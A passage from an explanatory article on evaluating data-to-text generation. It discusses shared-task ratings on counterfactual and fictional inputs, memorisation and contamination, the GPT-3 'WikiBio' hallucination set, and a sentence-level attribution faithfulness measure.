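| DCU-NLG-PBN | Mistral 7B | 5.52 | 5.09 | 5.32 |
| RDFpyrealb | Rules only | 5.27 | 5.19 | 5.25 |
| OSU CompLing | Llama 2 7B | 4.91 | 4.49 | 4.28 |
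| DCU-NLG-Small | Rules and T5 | 4.63 | 4.06 | 4.24 |

The five systems with a language model lost an average of 0.45 points on counterfactual inputs and 0.35 on fictional ones. RDFpyrealb is a useful control because it contains no language model and so has no memory of Wikipedia. Its ratings barely changed, which suggests that raters weren't simply marking strange facts down.

This is better evidence than the ChatGPT study provides that familiar facts are easier to describe faithfully, but the effect was moderate, and it may reflect more than faithfulness. The systems with language models also got lower ratings for grammar and fluency on the altered inputs, and people who rated a text as less fluent tended to rate it as less accurate.

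If conflict with memory were the main cause, counterfactual inputs should have been harder than fictional ones. They were harder for SaarLST, DCU-NLG-PBN and DCU-NLG-Small, but DipInfo-UniTo and OSU CompLing did worse on the fictional inputs. Unusual names and impossible dates may cause difficulties of their own.

A new dataset may still contain facts that language models have already seen. On the same criterion, RDFpyrealb's rating fell from 5.47 on the WebNLG inputs to 5.00 on the newly collected Wikidata facts, while SaarLST's rose from 5.50 to 5.81. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that the language models did better because they had already read about these facts in Wikipedia. RDFpyrealb's rules may also not have covered some of the new kinds of fact.

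### What artificial inputs can't test

Fictional inputs can't show how often a model adds true facts from memory, because there are no true facts about an invented person. They can show only that the model adds something. The test set of fictional biographies in *SynthBio* has the same limitation.

Altered facts can also be implausible in ways that real tables rarely are. One of Axelsson and Skantze's counterfactual examples has a person born in 1975 taking part in a sporting event in 1970. If a model changes or omits the event, the cause may be the contradiction rather than memorized facts about the person.

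Artificial inputs can also become contaminated once researchers publish them. Sedoc and colleagues therefore held back half of the shared task's data for later release.

The inputs in both studies were short lists of facts, without the merged cells, unclear headers and missing values of Wikipedia's election tables. A researcher could test memory on those tables by swapping the two candidates' results. Norton's table would then list 11,306 votes for her and 134,996 for her Republican opponent, Sprague Simonds. A model that still named her the winner would contradict its input.

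That error alone wouldn't prove that the model remembered the election. It might have misread the columns, or assumed that the incumbent had won. The researcher would need to repeat the test with the same numbers and labels but with invented names:

Effect of memory ≈ error rate with real names − error rate with invented names

If the model named the wrong winner in 12% of the tables with real names and 5% of those with invented names, recognising the candidates would account for about seven percentage points of the error rate, and the other five would have occurred anyway.

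### When "WikiBio" means something else

Some results reported under the name WikiBio come from tests of memory rather than of reading a table. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) introduced a set of 238 biographies written by GPT-3, also called WikiBio, to test methods of detecting false statements. The people were drawn from the longest 20% of articles in the original WikiBio's test set. GPT-3 had to write each biography from memory because its prompt only introduced a Wikipedia passage about the person.

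Annotators then labelled the 1,908 sentences for factual accuracy. They found major inaccuracies in 39.9% and minor ones in 33.1%, and judged the remaining 27.0% accurate.

Later papers name the set differently. *Citation-Enhanced Generation for LLM-based Chatbots* (2024) uses "WikiBio GPT-3", which distinguishes it from the original, while *SelfCheck-Eval* (2025) uses only "WikiBio". The scores in these papers usually show how well a program finds inaccurate sentences, not how often a model hallucinates. A program that flagged every sentence would be right 73% of the time, because 1,392 of the 1,908 sentences contain an inaccuracy.

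The set gives a rough idea of how much GPT-3 could recall about the people in WikiBio. Only 27% of GPT-3's sentences were accurate, so it could seldom have supplied an infobox's facts from memory, even for people with long articles. Newer models may remember much more.

In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) also used WikiBio's real infoboxes, but to study a different kind of faithfulness. They turned each infobox into separate sentences, asked language models to write a biography using only those facts, and then trained a program to identify which input sentences had influenced a given sentence in the biography.

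They call such an explanation faithful if the sentences it selects really affect the output. To measure this, they have the model write the biography again, once from the selected sentences alone and once from all the others:

Faithfulness gap = S − C

S measures how much of the original output sentence the model still produces when given only the selected facts, and C measures how much it produces without them. If S is much higher than C, the explanation has found the facts the model used, but the output may still misrepresent them. For example, if a model called Frank Lino an attorney because his photograph's caption mentioned the FBI, an explanation that identified the caption would be faithful in this sense, even though the biography would be wrong.

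Removing facts this way could also help detect memory. If a model still gave Lino's correct birth date after a researcher deleted it from the input, the date must have come from memory or a guess. Rezaee and colleagues used the deletions only to test explanations, so their WikiBio scores don't show how often this happened.
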